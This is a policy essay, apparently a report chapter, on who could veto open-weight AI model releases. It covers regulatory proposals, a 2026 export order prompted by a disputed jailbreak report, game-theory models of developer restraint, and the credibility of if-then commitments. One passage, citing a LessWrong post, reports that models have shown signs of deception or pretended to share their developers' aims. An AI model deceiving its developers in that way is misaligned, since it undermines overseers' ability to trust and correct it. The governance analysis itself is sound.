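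## Who should have the power to stop a release?

A government that knows a model is dangerous still needs a way to stop the developer from publishing the weights. At present, the developer usually decides alone. DeepSeek's release committee can turn down a model, but its members work for DeepSeek. They know the model better than any outsider and can decide within days, but they are also aware that a refusal would hurt their employer.

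Four other kinds of body could have this power instead:

| Who decides | Knowledge of the model | Independence | Speed | Accountability | Reach over foreign developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own committee | Best | None | Days | To the company's owners | None |
| Industry standards body | Good, if developers cooperate | Partial, because developers fund it | Weeks | To its board and a supervising agency | Through access to the home market |
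| Licensing agency | Depends on its budget and testers | From developers, less so from politicians | Weeks or months | To courts and the legislature | Through access to the home market |
| National-security authority | Good on attackers, uneven on models | From developers, not from the government of the day | Hours | Weak, because it works in secret | Market access and sanctions |
| International body | Depends on its members | From any one company or country | Probably slowest | To many governments | Widest, if the US and China both join |

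None of these bodies has both the developer's knowledge and real independence. The two main proposals of 2026 therefore separate testing a model from acting on the results.

### Two proposals for outside testing

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, Amodei compares advanced models to aircraft, which need approval from the US Federal Aviation Administration. Anthropic had until then mostly supported transparency laws, but he now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules. He proposes that outside testers examine every model above a compute threshold for four risks: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then "block or deter" deployment of a model with unacceptable risks. Its power would cover only those four risks, with protections against political favouritism.

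Anthropic (2026) released a more detailed framework with the essay. It covers developers that train models using more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. An agency could act if a developer skipped the required reports or evaluations, if the evaluator lacked independence, skill, time or access, or if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe. To prevent abuse, lawmakers could bar the agency from acting on its own view of the risk, or require it to seek every remedy from a court.

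The framework suits hosted models better than open weights. In extreme cases the agency could restrict access to a model already in use, but this would not affect downloaded copies. The framework would require outside evaluation only at regular intervals, so a developer could publish weights that no outsider had tested. A start-up with modest revenue and a small research budget would be exempt no matter how dangerous its model was. But the provision that evaluators assess models "as deployed", including active safeguards, works well for open weights, because evaluators would not count filters on the developer's servers when assessing a downloadable model.

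*A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, by Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis, proposes a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under federal supervision. Developers of the most capable models would at first submit them voluntarily for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the US. The body's board would include independent experts and open-source representatives, and the body would eventually write its own secret tests so that developers could not train for them. The rules could apply to open and closed models from any country.

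Open-weight models need testing before release. But Hassabis would use benchmark scores to decide which models are covered, and the body would update those scores as AI improves. An open model several months behind the frontier might never qualify for testing, even after becoming dangerously capable. Adding a fixed threshold for dangerous abilities alongside the moving one would close this gap.

Hassabis wanted the body running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations recounts that three days after his essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. Fortune (2026) considered the idea politically astute because the Trump administration had repeatedly rejected a licensing regime.

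### Queues, capture and competition with China

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, calls any such regulator "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. He argues that models would wait in long queues for approval, established companies would use the rules against competitors, and the US would fall behind China, which would not adopt the same constraints (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*).

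The worry about queues is reasonable. Suppose an agency can test 48 models a year, four at a time for a month each. If developers submit 60, 12 will be waiting at the end of the first year, and a new arrival will wait three months for testing. A legal deadline, after which the developer could go ahead, would solve this for hosted models because the agency could still intervene later. With weights, a missed deadline could lead to an irreversible release. A better rule would let the developer host the model once the deadline passes, but withhold the weights until the agency decides. If the agency still did nothing, the developer could go to court.

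Sacks accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it uses fear of AI to get rules that only Anthropic can easily meet. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* points out that closed laboratories stand to gain from more scrutiny of open models. Amodei replies that the rules he supports often exempt smaller companies or less capable models. These exemptions protect universities and most start-ups, but not companies like Moonshot, whose open models compete with Claude. Capture seems a greater danger in Hassabis's plan, where the leading companies would pay for most of the testing and help develop the first tests. Anthropic's framework suggests paying evaluators from a common fund and assigning them to developers at random, which would help under either proposal.

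Kahn answers the point about China by noting that its rules on labelling AI-generated content are already stricter than American ones. This reply is weak because a labelling rule hardly delays a release. A better reply is that the same tests could apply to every model in the American market. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes this for Chinese open weights too. But ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* notes that market access is the only reason Hassabis gives for foreign companies to take part. That may not be enough to persuade a developer that gives its weights away.

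Supporters of open models also fear that a veto would hinder research and the spread of defensive tools. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recommends that policymakers preserve a mix of open and proprietary models so that defensive tools can spread widely. A veto that applied only above a capability threshold would keep most of these benefits, provided officials did not lower the threshold whenever a foreign model became popular.

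### The export order of June 2026

The US government stopped a leading model for the first time days after Amodei's essay, without the kind of law he had proposed. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the US and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

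The cause was a reported jailbreak of Fable 5. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) explains that a researcher at Amazon found it and that Amazon's chief executive told officials. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Sacks said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. By contrast, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a narrow technique that found a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic also said that officials had given it only verbal evidence.

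The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. This avoids the public consultation that a new rule would need. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal basis novel and uncertain. The department cited two provisions. One concerns military-intelligence uses in a limited set of countries, including Russia and China, yet the order applied to every foreign national. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

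A larger difficulty was whether anyone had exported anything. Under American law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the US can count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country, but only if the technology is released to them. A Claude user sends a prompt and receives an answer without seeing the weights. The department had earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. It could argue that distillation lets users extract the technology through Claude's answers. But the rules on deemed exports already exclude compiled programs, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from them.

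A legal technology company sued on 23 June. Three days later, Commerce let a list of "trusted partners" use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the remaining controls on both models, ending 18 days of restrictions. Access to Fable 5 began to return on 1 July, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

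This episode shows why a national-security authority is attractive in an emergency but otherwise hard to trust. It acted within hours, faster than any licensing agency could. But it did not publish a standard or its evidence, and Rozenshtein mentions reports that it had no plans to control other models with similar hacking ability. Anthropic was also suing the Pentagon over an earlier blacklisting, so outsiders could not tell whether the order was about safety or politics.

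The order may also have made open weights more attractive, because an unpredictable veto over hosted models gives customers a reason to prefer models that nobody can switch off. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order. *Anthropic's Fable model is back* (Kahn, 2026) reports that customers, especially in Europe, now doubted whether they could rely on American models for anything essential, and that more American companies were discussing open models.

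### Why export law fits published weights badly

The June order worked because a single company ran both models. With open weights, officials would have to act before publication, and American export law is poorly suited to that.

Under export controls, the government's authority over model weights weakens as a developer distributes them more freely. Rozenshtein calls weights the "cleanest fit" for these controls because, unlike hosted access, they are the technology itself. If a company privately sent its weights to a customer abroad, Commerce would have a much better legal argument than it had against Anthropic. But the regulations exclude software that is already widely available to the public.

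Export licensing is also hard to apply to a public download, because officials normally judge an export by who will receive it and what for, and a public download has no particular recipient or purpose. The R Street Institute argues that export controls need physical chokepoints, such as machines with serial numbers that inspectors can trace, but Khawam suggests that controls may still work on the companies that host or distribute a model.

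Commerce could instead send its letter before an American developer uploads the file. The developer would probably argue that the order violates the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Courts are especially reluctant to uphold bans imposed before publication. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the amendment protects source code, because programmers use code to exchange ideas. Weights are a harder case, since nobody writes them line by line or reads them. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) describes it as unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections regardless.

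In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court ruled that a film censor must go to court promptly, prove its case there, and hold up the film only briefly in the meantime. If courts applied these requirements to model weights, the US government could not simply adopt "closed unless shown safe" as law, because that rule puts the burden of proof on the developer. A developer could still adopt it voluntarily.

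A veto could be designed to meet these requirements. Outside testers would have 30 days with any model near a published threshold, including time to try retraining it for harmful uses. If the model crossed the threshold, the agency would have another 14 days to ask a court to block publication of the weights, using the test results as proof. The developer could host the model throughout. A national-security authority could issue an emergency order, but it would lapse after a few days unless a judge extended it. Without a judge's approval, a release could be delayed by about six weeks at most, which is short compared with the months-long lag between closed and open models.

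### Washington's options against Chinese models

Such an American veto would not cover the strongest open models, which are Chinese. After Moonshot presented Kimi K3 in July 2026, parts of the Trump administration revived earlier efforts to keep such models out of the country, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). The Commerce Department had drafted rules by the summer of 2025, but advisers who preferred lighter regulation blocked them. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 and White House staff changes strengthened the supporters of restrictions.

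Axios lists the options that officials had considered:

- an executive order allowing US companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches;
- the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that American companies may not supply without a licence;
- restrictions based on the security of supply chains;
- an official warning against using Chinese models.

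By 24 July the administration was trying to separate open weights, which it supported in general, from distillation, which it accused Moonshot of using to copy Anthropic's models (Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026). China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation was common in both countries (CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*).

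None of these measures would give Washington a veto over a Chinese release. They would affect which models American companies use and what Moonshot can buy, but people elsewhere could still download the weights. The threat of losing American business might make a developer more cautious about its next model. But a penalty for distillation would apply whether or not the model was dangerous, so it would do little to encourage caution about hacking or biology.

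### What Beijing could do

The Chinese government has the most direct power over these releases. Webster has no doubt that it could stop a company from publishing weights, "whether through legal or other means". China already restricts some technology exports, and used that power in 2020 to gain a say over any sale of TikTok's recommendation algorithm. In July 2026, Beijing was apparently considering AI export restrictions that would cover open weights, according to Uren's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026).

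Xi Jinping endorsed both openness and control in a speech that month, so the speech supports either course. Webster thinks officials would restrict open releases only if they saw security risks that they could not reduce and that outweighed the economic and reputational benefits.

He doubts that fear of dissidents would lead Beijing to block model releases, because the state already monitors China's internet closely and the best models need expensive hardware. A cyber disaster traced to a Chinese model is a more plausible trigger, since it could damage Chinese systems as well as the country's reputation. A demonstration that a model could help create a new pathogen might also change officials' minds, though they could respond by requiring developers to filter training data. Officials may also expect American laboratories to encounter any new danger first, which would give Beijing time to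 block the Chinese models that follow.

Webster asked in August whether Beijing would tolerate an open model as capable as Mythos. In November, Moonshot released the weights of one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the government did not stop it. Beijing's limit, if it has one, is apparently above that level of hacking ability. Relying on American laboratories to find the dangers first is also risky, because they may not disclose what they find, and a Chinese developer could release a model before officials understood the dangers.

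Chinese and American officials could hold developers to the same limit if they agreed on one, but they disagree about who should lead an international body. ITPro reports that China has called for a global AI organisation open to every country. OpenAI's Sam Altman prefers one led by the US and has suggested starting with the G7, which excludes China. A body without China would leave out the developers whose open-weight releases matter most. A more realistic first step would be for each government to keep its own veto and share test results with the others.

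### Where authority lies today

| Developer | Who decides on publication | What the government can do |
|---|---|---|
| American, such as Thinking Machines Lab | The company | Review closed models that developers volunteer. It has no dedicated power over open weights, and an export order against publishing them would be legally untested |
| European, such as Mistral | The company | The European Commission can demand changes to a model, or its restriction, withdrawal or recall |
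| Chinese, such as DeepSeek or Moonshot | The company, through an internal committee at DeepSeek | Stop the release by legal or informal means, with no published threshold |

The European power comes from Article 93 of the AI Act. The Commission can fine a company that disobeys up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Like the Act's other rules on these models, this power also applies to foreign developers. It is the clearest legal power of the three, but a European developer does not need the Commission's approval before publishing a model, so a recall could come too late.

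## What does one developer's restraint achieve if others release?

Withholding a dangerous model keeps its capability from the public only until someone else publishes a comparable model. Another developer might do that because it wrongly believes the release is safe, or because it knows the danger but doesn't want to lose users to a rival. Better information helps prevent such mistakes but does little to reduce the pressure to compete.

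### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider groups in which any member can take a step that affects everyone. Even if every member wants what is best for everyone, the group will act too often because the most optimistic member decides, an effect they call the unilateralist's curse. It applies to model weights because one release is enough to make a capability public.

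Suppose *n* developers have similar models that are too dangerous to publish, and each has an independent chance *q* of wrongly judging its model safe. The chance that at least one of them publishes is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

If each developer independently has a probability *q* of 0.1 of publishing the weights, the chance that at least one does is 41% for five developers and 65% for ten, even if none of them is greedy or unusually careless. If one of the five decides never to publish, there is still a 34% chance that at least one of the other four will, so its restraint reduces the risk by only seven percentage points.

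Assuming that mistakes are independent probably overstates the curse, since developers use many of the same tests. If a shared flaw in the tests accounts for half of each developer's 10% chance of error, the chance that at least one of five developers errs falls from 41% to about 28%. But consulting the other developers would not correct a mistake that all of them had made.

### Remedies, and the cost of a veto

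One remedy is for developers to share their evidence before anyone publishes, but Bostrom and colleagues note that sharing can itself spread dangerous information and that people often still disagree after seeing the same facts.

A developer that can't consult the others can still correct for the unilateralist's curse. If it alone wants to publish, it has probably overestimated the benefits more than anyone else, much as the winner of an auction has often paid too much. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the correction for a case in which the true values of possible actions and the errors in estimating them vary by similar amounts. A single agent should act on any estimate above zero. With two agents, each should require an estimate at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero, and with four, a full standard deviation. So a developer should require a larger estimated benefit when more companies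 could make the same release.

Developers could also let the group decide, for example by following a law, appointing one decision-maker or holding a vote. A developer may still disagree with the decision as long as it complies. The table compares several rules for five developers, assuming each has a 10% chance of misjudging a dangerous release as safe and the same chance of misjudging a safe one as dangerous.

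| Rule | A dangerous release goes ahead | A safe release is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any developer may publish | 41% | 0.001% |
| One appointed developer decides | 10% | 10% |
| Three of the five must agree | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Four of the five must agree | 0.05% | 8% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 41% |

Giving every developer a veto reverses the unilateralist's curse, because the most pessimistic developer then decides. Bostrom and colleagues compare this with the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution. When a mistaken release would be much worse than a mistaken delay, requiring four out of five developers to approve a release looks like a better compromise than requiring all five.

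The outcome of a vote also depends on who votes. A vote among open-weight developers would favour release, since it would leave out companies that had already decided not to publish weights because of the danger. Bostrom and colleagues raise this problem in general terms and suggest that the people affected might deserve a vote too.

Critics object that deferring to the group would have prevented a lot of good. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues themselves doubt whether history supports their principle of deferring to the group. Bostrom and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War when most of his colleagues with access would presumably have objected, but they add that people may remember the successes of lone dissidents better than the failures. The objection is a good reason not to require agreement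 for ordinary releases, but it is weaker for a model near a catastrophic threshold, where one mistake could outweigh many successes.

### When developers know the danger

Competition can produce a harmful release even if every developer judges the danger correctly. Suppose two developers, A and B, have equally dangerous models. A developer that publishes alone gains 4 in users and investment, and its rival loses 3. If both publish, neither gains an advantage. Any release also costs each developer *h*, its own share of the harm, and a second release adds no further harm. A's results are:

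| What happens | A's result | If *h* is 2 | If *h* is 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A publishes | 4 − *h* | 2 | −2 |
| Only B publishes | −3 − *h* | −5 | −9 |
| Both publish | −*h* | −2 | −6 |

When *h* is 2, A does better by publishing, whether or not B does. B is in the same position, so both publish and end up at −2, although both would prefer that neither published. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise by B to withhold wouldn't help, because A would gain even more by publishing alone.

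When *h* is 6, A would rather withhold if B does, and would publish only for fear that B would publish and leave it behind. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Both developers will withhold if each is confident enough that the other will. With these figures, A should withhold if it thinks the chance of B publishing is below 40%.

The example changes from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game when *h* rises above 4, the point at which a developer's share of the harm equals its gain from publishing alone. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* similarly treats a laboratory's private payoff as its profit minus the share of the harm it bears. If the total harm is 20, the boundary is at a 20% share for each developer. Legal liability could therefore turn one game into the other by changing that share.

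The risk of hacking probably puts developers in something closer to a prisoner's dilemma, because most of the damage would fall on strangers. The risk of biological weapons is more likely to create an assurance game, because a pandemic would also threaten the developer's own staff, customers and country.

Honest mistakes make it harder for developers to rely on each other's restraint. If A has four rivals, it could fall behind when any one of them publishes. For the chance of that happening to stay below 40%, each rival's chance of publishing must be less than about 12%. If each had a 10% chance of publishing through honest error alone, the combined chance would already be 34%. Developers who want to cooperate therefore need reliable shared tests as well as good intentions.

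### Was GLM-5.2 the model that someone else would release anyway?

In June 2026 the US government restricted foreign access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 one day later (*Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*). Sivesind (2026) reported in *Alert* that the open model had matched Mythos at finding bugs. This looked like strong evidence that holding back American models achieves nothing.

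Z.ai presented GLM-5.2 on 13 June, but SemiAnalysis, a research firm, dates the public weights repository to 16 June, and CAISI gives the same release date. The American order could hardly have caused Z.ai to build the model, since training a model of 744 billion parameters takes much longer than a day. At most, the order could have affected when Z.ai announced it.

GLM-5.2 was also comparable only on some tasks. According to eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (2026), tests by the security companies Semgrep and Graphistry suggested that it was competitive at specific kinds of flaw detection and security investigation. CAISI's broader tests found a large gap between GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 solved 39.3% of a set of difficult hacking puzzles, while Mythos Preview solved 65.6%, and the gap was wider for turning flaws into working attacks. CAISI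 did not include the two restricted models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, so its results don't directly measure how far behind them GLM-5.2 was. But GLM-5.2 was well behind even Mythos Preview, which was two months older than the restricted models.

In November, Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model comparable to Mythos 5. The prediction that "someone else will release it anyway" came true in this case, but its timing was off by about five months.

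The delay is usually much shorter when an open-weight developer holds back, because its rivals are close behind. If Moonshot had withheld Kimi K3 in late July, the public would still have had GLM-5.3 about a month later, and that model was better at exploiting flaws.

People can also be wrong about what their rivals are doing. Bostrom and colleagues describe how the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that uranium could produce an explosive chain reaction, and at first told nobody. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he told colleagues and set off the British bomb project. He later decided he had overestimated the German threat.

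A release can also make later releases more likely. Other developers can study the published weights or train them further, and those that were withholding their own weights have less reason to keep doing so. A developer that releases because it expects a rival to publish soon can therefore help bring that about. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* leaves out this effect because its model assumes that the developer's actions do not change the rate at which others obtain substitutes.

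### What a few months are worth

Suppose a comparable release is certain to follow after *d* months. Suppose also that defenders start preparing as soon as the capability appears in a closed model, and that their work halves the yearly harm from a public version every *k* months. Withholding for *d* months then prevents this share of the total harm:

1 − 2^(−*d*/*k*).

| Time defenders need to halve the harm | Prevented by a one-month delay | Prevented by a five-month delay |
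|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 11% | 44% |
| 1 year | 6% | 25% |
| 5 years | 1% | 6% |

A delay prevents the largest share of the harm when defenders work quickly. Software defenders can, although the backlog of unpatched flaws after Project Glasswing suggests that the table's first row is too optimistic. Defences against a pandemic weapon are probably closer to the last row.

Preventing even a small share of a very large harm can be worthwhile. Greenblatt very roughly estimates that open models that help amateurs make biological weapons would cause 100,000 expected deaths a year. At that rate, a five-month delay would save about 40,000 lives in expectation, even if nobody used the time to prepare.

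The delay also deprives the public of several months of the benefits of open weights, though hosted access can replace some of them. The calculations treat defenders as equally fast with or without the weights, which is wrong if they need the weights for their work. Withholding is therefore less valuable when a later release is certain, but it may still be worthwhile. A developer whose rivals are a month behind has a much weaker case for waiting than one with a five-month lead, unless it can persuade those rivals to wait too.

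### Pledges that bind only if others join

Several developers who withhold a dangerous capability can delay its release much longer than one can alone. Suppose four developers would each be ready to publish it after a random time that averages one year. The first release then comes after three months on average. If one developer withholds, the average rises by one month, to four months. A second developer withholding adds two more months, and a third adds another six, bringing the average to a year.

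A developer might sign a conditional pledge, promising to withhold any model above an agreed level of hacking ability if three named rivals promise the same. It can sign without risk of being left behind, because the pledge doesn't bind it until the others have signed. In an assurance game, such a pledge may be enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, each developer still gains by breaking the pledge once it is in force, so the pledge also needs a penalty, such as a large payment or loss of access to a market.

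An agreement to withhold weights is easier to police than a limit on secret training because publication is easy to detect. But the other developers learn of a breach only when it is too late to reverse, so they need to agree on the tests and examine each model before release. Otherwise a developer could break the agreement unintentionally by misjudging its own model.

The pledge should also not depend on every developer in the world signing, because a single refusal would then defeat it. Requiring signatures from only the few developers nearest the threshold would be more practical. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that if a country refuses to be bound by a vote, excluding it from the vote might be fairer and might encourage other countries to accept the result. By the same reasoning, only developers that sign should help to set the limit.

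Existing company policies include only part of this idea. OpenAI's 2025 framework and DeepSeek's tiers both take into account what rivals release, but neither commits its company to withholding a model if rivals do the same.

American microbiologists set an encouraging precedent in mid-1974, when they agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. Bostrom and colleagues report that the pause held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, where participants agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. AI companies would find a similar pause harder, because they compete for customers and investors, and many of the most important ones are in rival countries.

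Governments could reduce what developers lose by showing restraint. Hedlin proposes that the US government promise to pay developers tens of billions of dollars for American open models that meet set standards of performance and safety. In the example, a payment for staying within the limit would reduce the advantage of exceeding it. Chinese developers wouldn't be paid unless Beijing did something similar.

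### The Paris Call and the talks between the US and China

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026 is the broadest recent attempt at coordination between governments and companies. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories, including France, the UK, Japan, OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Hugging Face. The next day, Stanciuc (2026) counted six countries and ten companies in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and neither list includes DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai or Alibaba.

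The declaration's signatories agreed to develop a common framework for evaluating models, publish non-sensitive findings and share warnings of serious incidents. This could reduce mistakes in judging how dangerous a model is, which would weaken the unilateralist's curse. The declaration does much less to address competition, because it sets no common risk limits. The French safety group CeSIA complained that it is too weak.

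Developers only "acknowledge the risk" that people will remove safeguards from open weights, and the importance of addressing it while preserving the benefits of open development. They also promise to be able to shut down models "within their control", which excludes downloaded copies. Hugging Face is a signatory and distributes weights, so it could help enforce a limit if the signatories ever agreed on one.

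The US and China have been negotiating separately. In May they agreed to hold talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). In September they established a regular dialogue and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent planned to use the dialogue to share methods for testing models (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). But shortly before the November meeting, the two governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

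The meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November produced no public limit on releasing weights. President Trump opposed global AI rules there, while Xi Jinping called for the US and China to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent later said the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails", which is weak evidence for a limit on any particular kind of model.

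Biological weapons may be the best place to start cooperating. In Anthropic's July statement, Amodei suggests that limited cooperation to prevent AI-assisted biological weapons may be possible because it is in China's interest too. Developers would also lose few legitimate customers by making a pledge confined to that danger. An agreement on hacking would be harder to reach, because the US and Chinese governments both want hacking skills for themselves.

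## Would an open-weight developer keep a promise to stop releasing?

A developer promises to withhold dangerous weights before it has a dangerous model. Once it has one, that model may be the best it has ever made, and users and investors may be waiting for its release. The promise is credible if others have good reason to expect the developer to keep it even then, either because keeping it will still be in the developer's interest or because people would notice a breach and penalize the developer.

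A promise can be sincere and still be broken, as the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in 1977 with the example of a flood plain. A government that wants nobody to build there announces that it will never pay for flood defences. People expect it to change its mind once there are houses to protect, so they build, and the government then pays.

### When breaking the promise pays

Suppose that publishing a model's weights would be worth *G* more to a developer than offering hosted access alone. If the developer has promised not to publish and does so anyway, outsiders find out with probability *d*, and it then loses *P* in trust, fines or contracts. It also bears *h*, its own share of the harm. Keeping the promise is in its interest if

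*dP* + *h* > *G*.

People can easily overestimate *d*. Everyone can see that a company has published a model's weights, but it is much harder to see whether the model was above the limit at which the company promised to withhold it. With *G* at 40, *P* at 50, *h* at 5 and *d* at 20%, a developer that breaks its promise loses 15 on average and gains 40, so a purely self-interested developer would publish.

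A limit on capability also applies only to a developer's most capable models, which are usually the most valuable ones to release. If none of its models has reached the limit, years of compliance are little evidence of what the developer will do when one does.

### If-then commitments

Most AI companies' safety promises are if-then commitments. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, Karnofsky (2024) defines these as promises that if a model has a certain capability, the developer will delay it unless certain protections are in place. He calls the capability a tripwire.

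In his main example, the tripwire is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Once a model has this ability, the developer may deploy it only where a determined person would reliably fail to get that advice, and may store the weights only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. If the developer can't meet both conditions, it should neither deploy the model nor keep it.

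Published weights meet neither condition, because anyone can download them and remove the model's refusals. For an open-weight developer, the commitment is therefore a promise not to publish. Such a developer gives up more by keeping it than a closed company does, because a closed company can pay for filters and security and keep selling the model.

Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, thinks it appeals to people who disagree about how soon the danger will come. It gives protections to those who expect the danger soon, while sceptics expect to pay for little more than tests. But a company that signs because it never expects to reach the tripwire may not have thought much about whether it would stop releasing weights if it did.

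People may also move a tripwire as models approach it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on LessWrong, argues that a cautious person in 2020 would have called for a pause once models showed signs of deception or pretended to share their developers' aims. Models have since done these things or come close, and development has continued. No company had signed such a commitment, and tripwires are easy to pick with hindsight. Still, the post is a good argument for writing limits down before the behaviour they cover starts to seem normal.

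### What each company would lose by stopping

The gain from publishing, *G*, depends on how else a company can earn money from its best model.

| Company | What open weights bring it | What it could do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Influence over the tools that other developers use, and political support | Use the model in its own apps, which advertising pays for |
| Nvidia | More customers who need its chips | Sell chips to companies that host closed models |
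| DeepSeek | Users, reputation and recruits | Sell access through its own API |
| Moonshot | Users it lacks the chips to serve | License the weights privately to other hosts |
| Mistral | Its standing as Europe's open developer | Sell API access, or private copies to businesses |

Nvidia would lose little by withholding one of its own models. A general retreat from open weights would hurt it more, because it would leave Nvidia more dependent on a few very large customers, some of which design their own chips. Nvidia could therefore keep a promise to withhold its own models fairly easily while opposing a rule that applied to every developer.

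Moonshot probably has the most to lose for its size. Webster reports that it seeks a share of the revenue from outside companies that run its models. Such contracts could also make it easier to stop publishing, since Moonshot could give the weights only to hosts that agreed to monitor their users. But each additional host would increase the risk of a leak. In January 2024, an employee of a customer with early access leaked a Mistral model.

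Mistral could probably withhold a model from the public without losing its most valuable customers. It already has customers who pay for private copies, and AlgeriaTech's *The Company That Championed Open Source Just Changed Course* describes it as moving towards API sales to businesses.

These incentives can change quickly, so a promise that suits DeepSeek or Moonshot now may not suit them in a year. In 2026 Alibaba, which has a large cloud business, released the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 only through its API, which Webster thinks was most likely for commercial reasons. With Qwen 3.8 it went back to publishing the weights of its top models. Meinhardt and Nong (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, are unsure whether the business strategies behind Chinese open-weight models will work in the long run, and see no guarantee that state support will continue.

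### Meta's changes of course

In his July 2024 essay "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", Mark Zuckerberg argued that Meta could afford to give its models away because it did not make its money by selling access to them. A year later he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it made open source.

In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model. Fortune (2026) called it even more proprietary than rivals' paid models, because outside businesses could get it only through a private preview for selected partners. Meta said it hoped to open later versions. In August it published Muse Glimmer, a family of small models for laptops, and promised the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model at the time. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by 2 September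 Meta had released a stronger version, 1.3, and had not decided whether to publish its weights. Meta released the promised 1.2 weights on 15 October as Muse Spark Open.

Business interests explain this sequence better than safety concerns do. If Meta had withheld the April model's weights because the model was dangerous, it would have needed a reason to release those of a more advanced one six months later. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) mentions extra safety training, but people who download the weights can remove much of that. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, suggests commercial and political motives for the return to open weights. Meta's recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, it wanted to reassure investors, and competing with Chinese open models gave it an argument for government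 support.

Safety may have played some part in Meta's decision. By October, stronger Chinese open-weight models were already available, so Meta could reasonably have concluded that its own release added less risk than it would have in April. But Meta did not publish a comparison that would let outsiders tell whether the decision was about safety or business.

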